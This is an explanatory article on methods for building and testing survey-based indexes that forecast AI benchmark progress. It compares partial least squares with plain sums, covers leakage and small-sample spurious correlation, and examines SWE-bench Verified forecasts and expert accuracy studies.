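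*Common Beliefs and Reality About PLS* (Henseler, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2014) replies to the criticism by arguing that it assumes the common factor model, in which a single latent variable explains all the correlations among a set of items and everything else in the answers is independent error. Henseler and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They looked at 72 management articles from 2012 that tested such models, and fewer than 10% contained one that the data did not reject. They prefer a composite model, which treats the score as a weighted sum of the items and allows the items to correlate for any reason.

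The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an improvement in measurement error. Plain sums already reduce random error, so the useful comparison is between PLS weights and equal weights. Rönkkö and Evermann simulated two latent variables with three items each and found that plain sums were more reliable than PLS-weighted sums. Henseler and colleagues repeated the simulation and added other conditions, running each 500 times.

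| Condition | PLS, Mode A | Plain sum | Best single item | Runs in which PLS beat the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link between the latent variables, 100 respondents | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.706 | 19% |
| Link of 0.3, 100 respondents | 0.843 | 0.862 | 0.751 | 49% |
| Link of 0.5, 100 respondents | 0.867 | 0.862 | 0.773 | 74% |
| Link of 0.3, 500 respondents | 0.868 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 84% |
| Link of 0.3, items of more unequal quality, 100 respondents | 0.871 | 0.867 | 0.842 | 76% |
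| Four latent variables with links of 0.3, 100 respondents | 0.858 | 0.862 | 0.727 | 59% |

Henseler and colleagues call these values reliabilities, but those for plain sums match the correlation between the score and the true latent variable. Squaring this correlation gives reliability as a share of variance, so 0.862 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.74.

Henseler and colleagues conclude from these results that PLS clearly outperforms plain sums under realistic conditions, but their averages support a weaker conclusion. PLS was ahead by about 0.005 in the conditions where it did better, and behind by 0.145 when the latent variables were unrelated. With four latent variables, its average was also slightly lower than the plain sum's, although it did better in most runs. Henseler and colleagues criticise the original simulation because published path models usually contain about eight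 latent variables and almost never two. But an index that predicts a single outcome is much closer to the two-variable case, and an analyst can't be sure beforehand that the link between the index and the outcome is strong.

#### What matters for prediction

Correcting for measurement error doesn't solve this problem. Consistent PLS, which Dijkstra and Henseler introduced in 2015, estimates how strongly two latent variables would correlate if they were measured perfectly. It essentially divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the earlier example with five equally good items, the sum had a reliability of 0.77 and correlated with the outcome at 0.42. If the outcome is treated as free of error, the corrected correlation is 0.42 / √0.77, or about 0.48. This figure describes the theoretical relationship between expectations of progress and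 later results. But a forecaster has only the experts' actual answers, errors included, so the index's correlation with the outcome is still 0.42.

The argument about testing models also matters less for prediction. Henseler and colleagues accept that the usual checks in path modelling often fail to detect a wrong model. In one simulation, they assigned two items to the wrong latent variable, and the model still passed a common reliability check in 77% of runs. It passed a test that compares all the observed correlations with those the model implies in only about 1%. This second test would help a researcher who wants to claim that two groups of AI questions measure different attitudes. It can't show whether either group predicts benchmark results, and an index can predict well even if the theory behind its items is wrong.

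The most important criticism of PLS is that it can produce apparent links from chance correlations. When Rönkkö and Evermann simulated two unrelated latent variables, the estimated links clustered on either side of zero instead of at zero, because PLS weights the items to make the scores correlate. Henseler and colleagues found the same pattern for unrelated variables, but not with 500 respondents and a true link of 0.3. They also showed that three of the four methods they tried for calculating confidence intervals kept false positives near or below the intended 5%. Researchers can therefore use these intervals to see when a link may be due to chance, but the intervals don't make the weights more accurate.

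Rönkkö and Evermann accept that PLS may be useful for prediction, its original purpose, although they found no such use in the management studies they reviewed. In *Recent Developments in PLS*, Evermann and Rönkkö (2023) note that researchers still debate whether path modelling is better than simple sums. For AI surveys, the small number of past outcomes is a more immediate limit. PLS software can calculate weights from four survey waves, but a different four could easily reverse the order of the weights.

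## Testing an index against outcomes it has not seen

Because fitted weights partly follow the accidents of the sample, an index needs an out-of-sample test, which scores it only on outcomes that played no part in choosing its items or weights. For a yearly survey, the steps are:

1. Before the results exist, write down the items, the transformations, the outcome and the date on which to read it. For a benchmark, that includes the version, the software that gives the model its tools, and whether unreleased models count.
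2. Choose a scoring rule, such as the average absolute error, and the rival forecasts.
3. Fit the weights to earlier periods only. To turn the index into a forecast, regress past gains on past index values: gain = a + b × index.
4. Calculate the index from the new survey and publish the forecast.
5. When the result comes in, score the index and its rivals by the same rule.
6. Add the new case to the earlier ones, refit, and repeat with the next survey.

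### Four rival forecasts

In this invented example, the best score on a benchmark rose from 40% to 60% over the past year and reaches 82% a year later.

| Method | How the analyst gets the forecast | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Repeat the current best score | 60% | 22 points |
| Trend | Add last year's gain again, in log odds | 77% | 5 points |
| Median direct question | Take the median answer of 70% and add 5 points, the average shortfall in earlier surveys | 75% | 7 points |
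| Best single item | Regress past gains on the item that predicted best in earlier years | 72% | 10 points |
| Composite index | Regress past gains on the index | 80% | 2 points |

Beating a no-change forecast shows very little, because scores on most AI benchmarks rise every year. An index that regularly beats an extrapolation of the trend in published scores contains information that those scores lack. If it also beats the median answer to the question that asks for the forecast directly, the other questions are adding information, and if it beats the best single question, combining questions is worthwhile. The analyst has to choose that single question using earlier data, because choosing it after seeing the outcomes would make it look more accurate than it is.

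An index that forecasts less accurately than the trend can still be useful if it shows when progress is about to depart from the trend. To test this, the analyst adds a multiple of the index to the trend forecast, estimates that multiple using data from earlier years, and checks whether the combined forecast has smaller errors in later years than the trend alone.

### Why four waves are too few

Suppose that an item in AI Impacts' four-wave survey has nothing to do with the progress that follows, and that both vary from wave to wave as independent draws from normal distributions. For n waves, the probability density of the correlation r that an analyst would find by chance is proportional to

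(1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2)

With four waves the exponent is zero, so every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, and the correlation exceeds 0.9 in absolute value 10% of the time. If the analyst tries twelve independent items, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%.

| Number of cases | One unrelated item exceeds 0.9 | At least one of twelve exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 98% |
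| 4 | 10% | 72% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.5% |

With four survey waves, the strongest correlation between an outcome and any of twelve unrelated questions will average 0.92 in absolute value, and the chance that at least one exceeds 0.9 is 72%. Questions in a real survey correlate with one another, which lowers that chance towards 10%, but an analyst with dozens of questions to choose from could easily find a strong correlation that arose by chance.

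Fitting more weights makes an index match past outcomes more closely, even if its items are unrelated to those outcomes. With four cases, one unrelated item explains a third of the variation on average, two explain two thirds, and three explain all of it. The fit to past waves therefore can't show whether the weights are any good.

Holding back some waves for testing doesn't help much either. An analyst who fits the weights to three waves has one left to predict. Starting from two waves gives two tests, but a straight line passes through any two points exactly, so its fit would be no evidence that the trend is linear when the analyst makes the first forecast. An index no better than its rival would win both tests a quarter of the time. Only with five wins in a row would the probability of winning every test by chance fall below 5%.

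A modest advantage would take far longer to detect. If an index beat the median forecast in 60% of years, an analyst who only counted wins would need about 150 yearly tests for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Comparing the sizes of the errors or testing several benchmarks each year would reduce the number of years needed. But forecast errors on different benchmarks tend to be correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

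Many benchmarks are also newer than the survey. SWE-bench Verified first appeared in August 2024, so only the December 2024 wave can be tested against a later gain on that benchmark.

### Levels and changes

A survey index that rises over time will correlate with any rising benchmark score, which is why the outcome should be a gain and not a level. These invented numbers show how far the two can differ:

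| Survey | Index | Change in index | Best score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | – | 10% | – |
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 30% | +20 points |
| 3 | 0.9 | +0.7 | 45% | +15 points |
| 4 | 1.2 | +0.3 | 75% | +30 points |

The index and the score correlate at 0.95, but their changes correlate at −0.62, because the index rose most in the year when the score rose least.

Gains can mislead in the same way if they grow while the index rises. The analyst should then check whether a rise in the index was followed by a gain larger than the one before it. AI Impacts' survey waves are unevenly spaced, so the analyst should also convert changes to a yearly rate.

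Testing levels would keep all four waves as cases, but it would test the wrong thing. Testing changes leaves three cases, and if these are independent, there is a 29% chance that an unrelated item will have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the outcome gets into a forecast that is supposed to come before it. The forecast then looks more accurate than it could have been at the time.

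Choosing the items after seeing the results is a common way to overfit an index. An analyst might drop a question that predicted poorly, change the cutoff for extreme answers, or switch to a benchmark on which the index does better. Each choice can be reasonable, but together they fit the index to the outcomes without any formal estimation. Leaving out one survey wave at a time won't reveal the problem if the analyst has already used all the waves to choose the items. As part of the test, the analyst has to repeat the selection for every forecast, using only the data available at that point.

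When cases are in time order, random cross-validation causes leakage because it lets a model use later years to estimate earlier ones, which is usually easier than forecasting. Suppose the best scores from 2022 to 2025 were 20%, 30%, 45% and 60%. If a random split holds back 2024, a model can average 2023 and 2025 and get 45%, the correct score. A forecaster at the end of 2023, without the 2025 score, would have predicted 40% by repeating the last gain.

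Forecasts of the same outcome also provide only one test, however many people make them. On Cybench, the result for 2025 was 20 points above the median forecast in AI Digest's survey. A formula that raised every forecast by 10 points would have improved most of the several hundred answers, and treating those answers as independent would have produced seemingly overwhelming evidence for the formula. On SWE-bench Verified, where the median was 7 points too high, the same formula would have made most answers worse.

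### Testing a survey model on new respondents

Splitting respondents at random is a fair test if the aim is to predict how other people will answer. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, used this test on a PLS path model of attitudes to cars that drive themselves under some conditions but need a driver ready to take over. The data came from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries. The model predicted their intention to use such a car from their opinions about things like its usefulness, their enjoyment of it and the approval of people close to them. It also predicted some of those opinions from others. In all, it predicted answers to 19 questions.

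The software divided the respondents into ten groups, fitted the model to nine and predicted the answers of the tenth. It did this for each group in turn and repeated the whole procedure ten times. It also made two simpler predictions. One gave every respondent the average answer to the question, and the other used a linear regression to predict each answer from the individual questions without first combining them into latent variables.

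| Method | Average prediction loss | Questions on which PLS had smaller errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 1.148 | 19 of 19 |
| PLS path model | 0.676 | – |
| Plain linear model | 0.649 | 0 of 19 |

PLS reduced the loss by 41% compared with the average answer, but its loss was 4% larger than plain regression's. The 4% difference is small but far too consistent to be chance. An analyst who compared PLS only with the average would have missed it.

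In the data used to fit the model, the predictors explained 83% of the variation in the intention score. On new respondents, the model's squared errors for the five separate intention questions were only 38% to 55% smaller than those from predicting the average answer. Part of that gap arises because single answers are noisier than a combined score. Saravanos also found that usefulness and intention overlapped so much that people may have been expressing a general liking for the technology when they answered both.

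With so many respondents, regression can estimate a separate coefficient for every question quite precisely, so combining the questions first probably discards useful detail. But in *A SEM-NCA approach towards the impact of participative budgeting on budgetary slack* (2023), PLS had smaller errors than the linear model on all eight questions about leadership style and budget padding. The differences were again small, with a typical error of 1.152 against 1.161 on one question. An analyst with enough cases should therefore include plain regression in the comparison rather than assume that either method is better.

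The vehicle study couldn't test forecasts over time because respondents gave their opinions and intentions in the same questionnaire. It also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they later buy. For AI surveys, the equivalent would be predicting a respondent's benchmark forecast from the same person's HLMI date.

### Forecasting SWE-bench Verified from the trend

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested trend forecasts over time, and used no survey answers. They compared six ways of predicting the best benchmark scores. Two went straight from a model's release date, or from the amount of computation in its training, to the score. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability and then used it to predict the score:

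capability = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × capability + f)))

The second equation is S-shaped, which keeps the score between 0 and 100%. One measure of capability was the first principal component of models' scores on several benchmarks. The other was a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses.

The researchers put 38 models in order of release and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and finally fitted it to the three oldest and predicted the fourth. To avoid two sources of leakage, they calculated the principal component without the benchmark they wanted to predict and used only data available up to that point. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for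 models that set a new best score.

| Capability measure in between | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Adding a general measure of capability improved the forecasts based on release dates, but the comparison is noisy because few models set new records. Some test periods were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues caution that the results are weak evidence about longer forecasts. For their own predictions they used release dates and Arena ratings, because many leading models lacked the benchmark scores needed for the principal component.

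Their forecasts for January 2026 cover three of the benchmarks in AI Digest's survey for the end of 2025, so three of the four rivals can be compared. The no-change forecasts use the best scores after OpenAI announced o3.

| Benchmark | Result | No change | Trend | Median direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 71.7% | 87% | 88% |
| Cybench | 82% | 35% | 66% | 62% |
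| RE-Bench | 1.13 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 |

The trend was slightly more accurate than the median respondent on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and much less accurate on RE-Bench. Its RE-Bench forecast was likely to be too low because it used results that METR had obtained without much effort to get the best out of the models. Pimpale and colleagues also fitted their equations mostly to models from before the shift to longer reasoning, and warned that this could make the forecasts too low. Many survey respondents had already seen o3's results and could allow for the shift. To beat the better of these two forecasts on each benchmark, an index built from the 2025 survey would have needed errors below about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points on Cybench and 0.03 on RE-Bench.

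The 87% forecast was for models with the best available scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The best score came from Claude Opus 4.5, which set the record at its launch, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. Pimpale and colleagues give the forecast as 85% elsewhere in their paper, which would reduce the error from 6 points to 4.

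The researchers were much further off with a simple scaffold, for which they predicted 54%. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% on a leaderboard that gives every model only a command line and a basic loop. The software developer Simon Willison notes that all models on the leaderboard receive the same system prompt. This scaffold isn't identical to the one in the forecast, but the difference is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap. The researchers had expected better scaffolds to add 33 points, but the actual gain was about four.

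#### When the outcome changes

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that the best score would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). *Section 6*, notes on the company's technical report about the model, gives the model's score as 93.9%. The announcement came about a month after the predicted date, which is very good for a forecast with a two-year interval.

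As with Minerva's MATH score in 2022, the size of the error depended on when the score was read. A forecast of 90% would have been 9 points too high the day before the announcement and 4 points too low a day later. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, so a rule that counted only public models would have given a different result. On April 16, the best score by a public model was probably 87.6%, which There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists for Claude Opus 4.7 based on Anthropic's own figures.

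By then it was unclear what the score measured. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). Most of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions or required features that the instructions didn't mention. A model that failed every flawed problem would score at most about 84% on the full set of 500. Mythos Preview scored higher than that, and must have passed at least 50 of the flawed problems.

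OpenAI suspects that models sometimes pass because they saw the solutions in training. All three models it probed could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. *Section 6* reports the opposite conclusion for Mythos Preview, whose lead over other models remained when Anthropic filtered out problems the model might have memorised. If OpenAI's explanation is right, a forecast of 90% could come true without the improvement in programming that the forecasters had in mind.

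Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch also changed its measuring software in February 2026, upgrading the scaffold and raising token limits, and that scores rose significantly when it retested the models. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 problems and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A forecaster who had named Epoch's measurements as the outcome without specifying a version could have been right or wrong depending on which version was used.

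Naming a replacement benchmark in advance helps only if the replacement is sound. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, but it later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. The analyst could instead name a dated edition of a capability index as the fallback.

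## Whether combined answers have predicted better

No published study appears to have built a multi-item index from AI survey answers, by partial least squares or any other method, and tested it on later benchmark results. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, researchers at the policy institute RAND point out that too few AI forecasts in general have known outcomes to check how reliable the methods are. The nearest evidence is about whether individual respondents who give a certain answer to one question are more accurate on others.

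The RAND researchers nevertheless favour combining evidence, and recommend tracking many imperfect indicators instead of searching for one definitive measure. They note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. They think this agreement strengthens the evidence, although every method has serious limitations. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, report for example that the median Metaculus date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

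Agreement of this kind is weak evidence that a combined measure would predict progress. Nobody knows yet when human-level AI will arrive, so none of the dates has proved right. Survey respondents, traders and modellers also see the same new AI models. If they all revise their dates after a surprising release, the average of those dates will change after progress has sped up, which is too late to help a forecaster. Metaculus forecasts change more often than AI Impacts runs its survey, so an analyst could check whether the Metaculus forecasts moved before or after jumps in benchmark scores.

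### Early HLMI dates and accuracy

AI Digest's survey for 2025 is the closest test, because the same people gave a date for HLMI and forecast five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The group expecting it by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts but was about as accurate as the other group.

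| Expected HLMI | Mean accuracy score | Median accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | 0.023 |
| After 2030 | 0.059 | 0.088 |

Higher scores are better, and individual scores on the leaderboard run from about −6 to 2. The later group's mean is 0.073 higher. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large 39% of the time. This implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.24 for the later group's advantage. Either group could therefore have a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely, at least for these benchmarks in 2025.

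Epoch AI argues that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise rapidly and still put HLMI decades away, because they think benchmarks miss much of what HLMI requires. Epoch sees this as a key difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for much later dates. An index that averaged an HLMI date with benchmark forecasts would place someone with high forecasts and a late date near the middle, along with someone who held moderate views on both, although the two disagree about how AI will develop.

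Differences in when people responded can also be mistaken for differences in attitude. On FrontierMath, the median forecast from people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30 points below the eventual result, while the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10 points above it. The later respondents had more information, so their higher forecasts don't necessarily mean they were more optimistic or more skilled. Some people who gave low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified had started from a score of 55%, probably because the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened.

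An index that added up the benchmark forecasts would partly reflect whether someone replied before or after o3 was announced. The announcement gave people a reason to raise several forecasts at once, so the items would correlate and the index would look reliable. Subtracting the average answer for each period would correct for this, as with AI Impacts' two answer formats.

Epoch puts the maximum possible RE-Bench score at 1.82, the average of the maximum scores for the seven tasks, while AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) puts it at around 2.0. Some respondents forecast more than 1.82, and Epoch suspects that they had not considered the limit. People who forecast less than 0.9 rarely gave substantial reasons, and one called the answer a naive guess. Those in the middle of the range relied more on past rates of improvement. Having checked the maximum, or explained the forecast at all,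 may be a better sign of accuracy than an HLMI date, but Epoch doesn't test this.

### Why optimism can't stand in for accuracy

Each extra point of optimism reduces a forecast's error by a point if the result is above everyone's forecast, and increases it by a point if the result is below everyone's forecast. The next table gives the real results for three benchmarks and the forecasts of four invented respondents, with errors in brackets.

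| | Result | Cautious | Middle | Optimistic | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 82% | 50% (32) | 62% (20) | 74% (8) | 74% (8) |
| FrontierMath | 40.7% | 28% (12.7) | 40% (0.7) | 52% (11.3) | 40% (0.7) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 82% (1.1) | 88% (7.1) | 94% (13.1) | 82% (1.1) |
| Average error | – | 15.3 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| Optimism index | – | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The middle respondent gives the survey's actual medians. The index is the average of each person's three standardised forecasts, assuming a standard deviation of 12 points on Cybench and FrontierMath and 6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

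The optimistic respondent is more accurate than the cautious and middle ones on Cybench but the least accurate of all on SWE-bench Verified. On FrontierMath, the middle respondent is almost exactly right, and the cautious and optimistic ones miss by similar amounts in opposite directions. The selective respondent is by far the most accurate overall, because this person is optimistic about Cybench and cautious about SWE-bench Verified. Those two judgements cancel out in the index, so the selective respondent gets the same value as the middle one, whose average error is almost three times as large.

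Fitting the weights would not solve this if the analyst used the forecasts as items and their accuracy as the outcome. Partial least squares would probably give a positive weight to a high forecast for Cybench and a negative weight to a high forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which would only reproduce the 2025 results the analyst already knew. To find out whether some respondents have lasting skill, the analyst has to select respondents using one set of questions and test them on another, preferably from a later year.

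The median forecasts for 2025 were too high on some of the five benchmarks and too low on others, which helps explain why people with early HLMI dates had no clear advantage. If the medians had been too low on all five, these people would probably have looked more skilled, even if they had reasoned in the same way.

People who know a benchmark well can still be too optimistic about it. Epoch's reviewer wrote in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and later considered a forecast of 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that solved most of both groups would score close to 75%. The best score was 40.7%. The reviewer now thinks that these levels are a poor guide to which problems AI can solve, and that o3's sudden gain influenced the forecast too much.

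Expecting AI to matter more would also have improved some of the survey's forecasts about its effects and worsened others. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, so more optimistic respondents generally did better. The median forecast for the share of Americans who would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem was 2%, which was too high. The few respondents who forecast more than 5%, some of whom expected job losses and safety concerns to attract attention, were further off.

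Part of the revenue error came from information the survey gave all respondents. It listed starting revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch estimates that the total for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the survey's figure gives $14.1 billion, and tripling Epoch's gives $19.2 billion, so someone who assumed threefold growth would have had about a third less error with Epoch's figure. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold. An index of attitudes to AI might help with the growth rate, but it could not show that the starting figure was out of date.

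### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament checked whether participants' accuracy was related to their estimates of various risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' median risk estimates. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

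If short-run accuracy had correlated strongly with views on long-run risk, analysts could have given more weight to the long-run views of people with good short-run records. They could also have used a question about long-run risk to help identify good forecasters before any results were known. The tournament's results so far support neither use, but they don't rule out a modest correlation. Even with all 169 participants included, a true correlation of 0.2 would fail to reach statistical significance about a quarter of the time.

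Noise in the accuracy scores makes a relationship harder to detect. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores reflects lasting skill, and the rest depends on which questions happened to resolve and how. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and some belief would then appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. There are also fewer than 38 independent tests, because some questions concern related events, such as language models' scores on different benchmarks.

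The mix of subjects may also have hidden a connection between optimism and accuracy. Participants underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon capture. Someone who expected all technology to advance quickly would have scored better on the AI questions and worse on the climate ones. Scoring the AI questions separately would keep these effects from cancelling out. But the AI benchmark results were higher than most participants expected, so a separate score would mainly reward people who had expected fast progress.

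More questions will resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views of long-term risk. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did, whereas if he does not, the superforecasters will have a much smaller advantage, 99% to 91%. This one result could change the ranking of the two groups considerably without showing which would do better on other questions.

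### Skill at predicting other experts

Caviola and Saad used a measure of accuracy that doesn't require waiting to see what happens. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants included researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers and professional forecasters. For two questions, participants also predicted how others in their own field would answer. Caviola and Saad averaged each person's accuracy on those predictions and correlated this average with the other survey answers.

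Of about 50 correlations, four were significant at the usual 5% level. If none of the relationships were real and the tests were independent, two or three would be significant on average, and the chance of four or more would be 24%. Caviola and Saad therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.001, and none of the correlations met it.

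The most consistent pattern concerned how quickly digital minds would multiply. Participants estimated how long it would take, after the first digital mind appeared, for digital minds' combined capacity for welfare (roughly, how much they could benefit or suffer) to equal that of various numbers of humans.

| Equivalent number of humans | Correlation with skill at predicting peers | p-value | Median answer of the best quarter of peer predictors |
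|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.178 | 0.217 | 0 years |
| 1 million | −0.294 | 0.038 | 1 year |
| 1 billion | −0.341 | 0.016 | 2 years |
| 1 trillion | −0.365 | 0.009 | 9 years |

The negative correlations mean that people who predicted their peers better expected faster growth. Caviola and Saad suggest the pattern may be real, because it appears at all four levels and grows stronger at the higher ones, though they advise caution. But the three significant correlations in the table are closer to one finding than to three, because the answers depend heavily on one another. Capacity has to pass the level of a million humans before it reaches a billion.

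The researchers could have run fewer tests by combining the four growth questions into a composite index of expected speed before looking at the data, then testing that index once. If that had been their only planned test, the ordinary 5% threshold would have applied. Combining the questions now would not have the same benefit, because the researchers have already seen that this group produced some of the strongest correlations.

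Predicting one's peers is also a different skill from predicting AI. Caviola and Saad point out that a participant might do well by guessing who else was in the sample. Most participants had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, and someone who knew this could predict their answers without special insight into the subject. The same problem affects LEAP's questions about which scenario the panel will choose in 2030, because good answers depend partly on knowing the panel.

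### A test using LEAP

LEAP could eventually provide a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the panel's most accurate forecasters and find out what else they believe. In spring 2026, panelists forecast how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours. Once METR's figures are available, the institute can score the forecasts of length and check whether panelists who gave early dates made smaller errors.

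A comparison based on this one outcome would have the same weakness as the Cybench example. If the final time horizon is longer than nearly everyone expected, people who gave early dates for reaching eight hours will probably look more accurate. A useful test needs many questions, including some on which the median forecast was too high. The analyst could use the questions that resolve in 2026 to choose items that appear to identify good forecasters, then check whether those items still identify them on the questions that resolve in 2027.

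The analyst should also record the direction of each error. Suppose one panelist's forecasts are 10 points too high on two benchmarks and 10 points too low on two others, while a second panelist's are 10 points too low on all four. Their average absolute errors are the same, but adding 10 points to every forecast would make the second panelist's exactly right and leave the first panelist's average error unchanged. An index might predict this kind of consistent bias even if it can't predict who has better judgement.

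### What economic surveys can teach

Consumer surveys have existed for much longer than surveys about AI. Twenty years of consumer surveys cover 80 quarters of household spending, far more cases than any series of AI surveys yet provides. By Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per predictor, 80 quarters are enough to estimate weights for four or five questions.

Even with a long record, a correlation between a confidence index and later spending doesn't show that the index improves forecasts. Households may feel confident because jobs are plentiful and incomes are rising, which forecasters can already see in published statistics. If these statistics correlate at 0.6 with the next quarter's growth in spending and the index correlates at 0.5, how much the index adds depends on its correlation with the statistics.

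| Correlation between index and statistics | Variation explained by statistics alone | Variation explained by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36% | 36.1% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 44.0% |

These correlations are invented, but the same comparison applies to AI, with recent benchmark scores in place of jobs and incomes. Survey respondents know many of those scores, so their answers may repeat the published trend. An index is more likely to help if it includes questions about what the scores do not yet reflect, such as the results of unreleased models or the computing power companies plan to use.

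Households also have an advantage over most AI survey respondents because they are forecasting their own decisions. A family may plan to buy a car next year, or may cut its spending because it has become worried about money, so confidence can predict spending partly by influencing it. Most AI researchers are forecasting the work of a few companies that do not employ them, and their pessimism about a mathematics benchmark is unlikely to affect how well AI systems do on it. Employees of the leading AI companies are in a position more like the household's, but they may not be free to reveal what they know.

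Combining questions can also discard useful detail, as it probably did in Saravanos's study of attitudes to self-driving cars. Publishing the answers to each question alongside the index would keep that detail. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI models are becoming more impressive as quickly as people who expect human-level AI early predict, but more useful only as quickly as people who expect it late predict. If survey respondents came to agree with him, and raised their benchmark forecasts by one standard deviation while lowering their forecasts of AI's economic effects by the same amount, an index with equal weights would not change. The separate answers would show both shifts, and an analyst predicting benchmark scores could use the benchmark forecasts alone.

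## When the link between survey and outcome fails

An index that passes every test on past outcomes can still fail the following year, either because the survey is flawed or because AI development has changed.

### Errors that nearly everyone makes

Suppose respondents' forecasts of a benchmark score are 20 points too low on average. Standardising the answers subtracts the average, which removes any trace of the 20-point error. The correlations between items, Cronbach's alpha and the principal components would be the same if every forecast were 20 points higher and the average were right. No weighting of the items within one survey can therefore reveal the error, and the analyst discovers it only when the benchmark result comes in.

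If people generally overrate how much AI helps them, their survey answers can agree with one another and all be too high. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. Different measures of that change correlated moderately, and METR found only 3% of respondents' answers odd enough to remove. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR still has tentative reasons to doubt the size of these numbers.

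When forecasts share an error, nearly all the results fall on the same side of the medians. AI Digest's 2025 survey doesn't fit this pattern well. Its medians for the four benchmarks with percentage scores were 6.6 points too low on average, but the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Most of the error was specific to each benchmark. Adding 6.6 points to all four medians would reduce the average absolute error only from 10.1 points to 9.8, even though the correction is calculated from the same four results.

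Past outcomes can correct the level of a forecast only while the error stays stable. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated the MATH score by 38 points in their first year but did well in their second. Adding 38 points to the second forecast would have made it far too high. Averaging the correction over several surveys and applying only part of it reduces this risk, but the correction then adjusts slowly when the error really changes.

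### News during the survey

AI Digest kept its 2025 survey open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, when a third of the ranked forecasters had already answered. On FrontierMath, the median was roughly 10% in the early group and 50% in the later one, so the average of the two medians, weighted by group size, is about 37%. If OpenAI had waited until half the respondents had answered, that average would have been 30%, even though each person would have reasoned the same way. This difference would appear as a change in expectations in an index that compares yearly surveys.

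METR's addition of Claude Mythos Preview probably affected LEAP's eighth wave less, because it came on the 19th of the survey's 22 days.

The effect of a model release is recognisable if answers shift suddenly that day, and only on the questions relevant to the release. For example, the o3 announcement was a reason to raise a forecast for FrontierMath, but hardly a reason to expect more Americans to name technology as the country's main problem.

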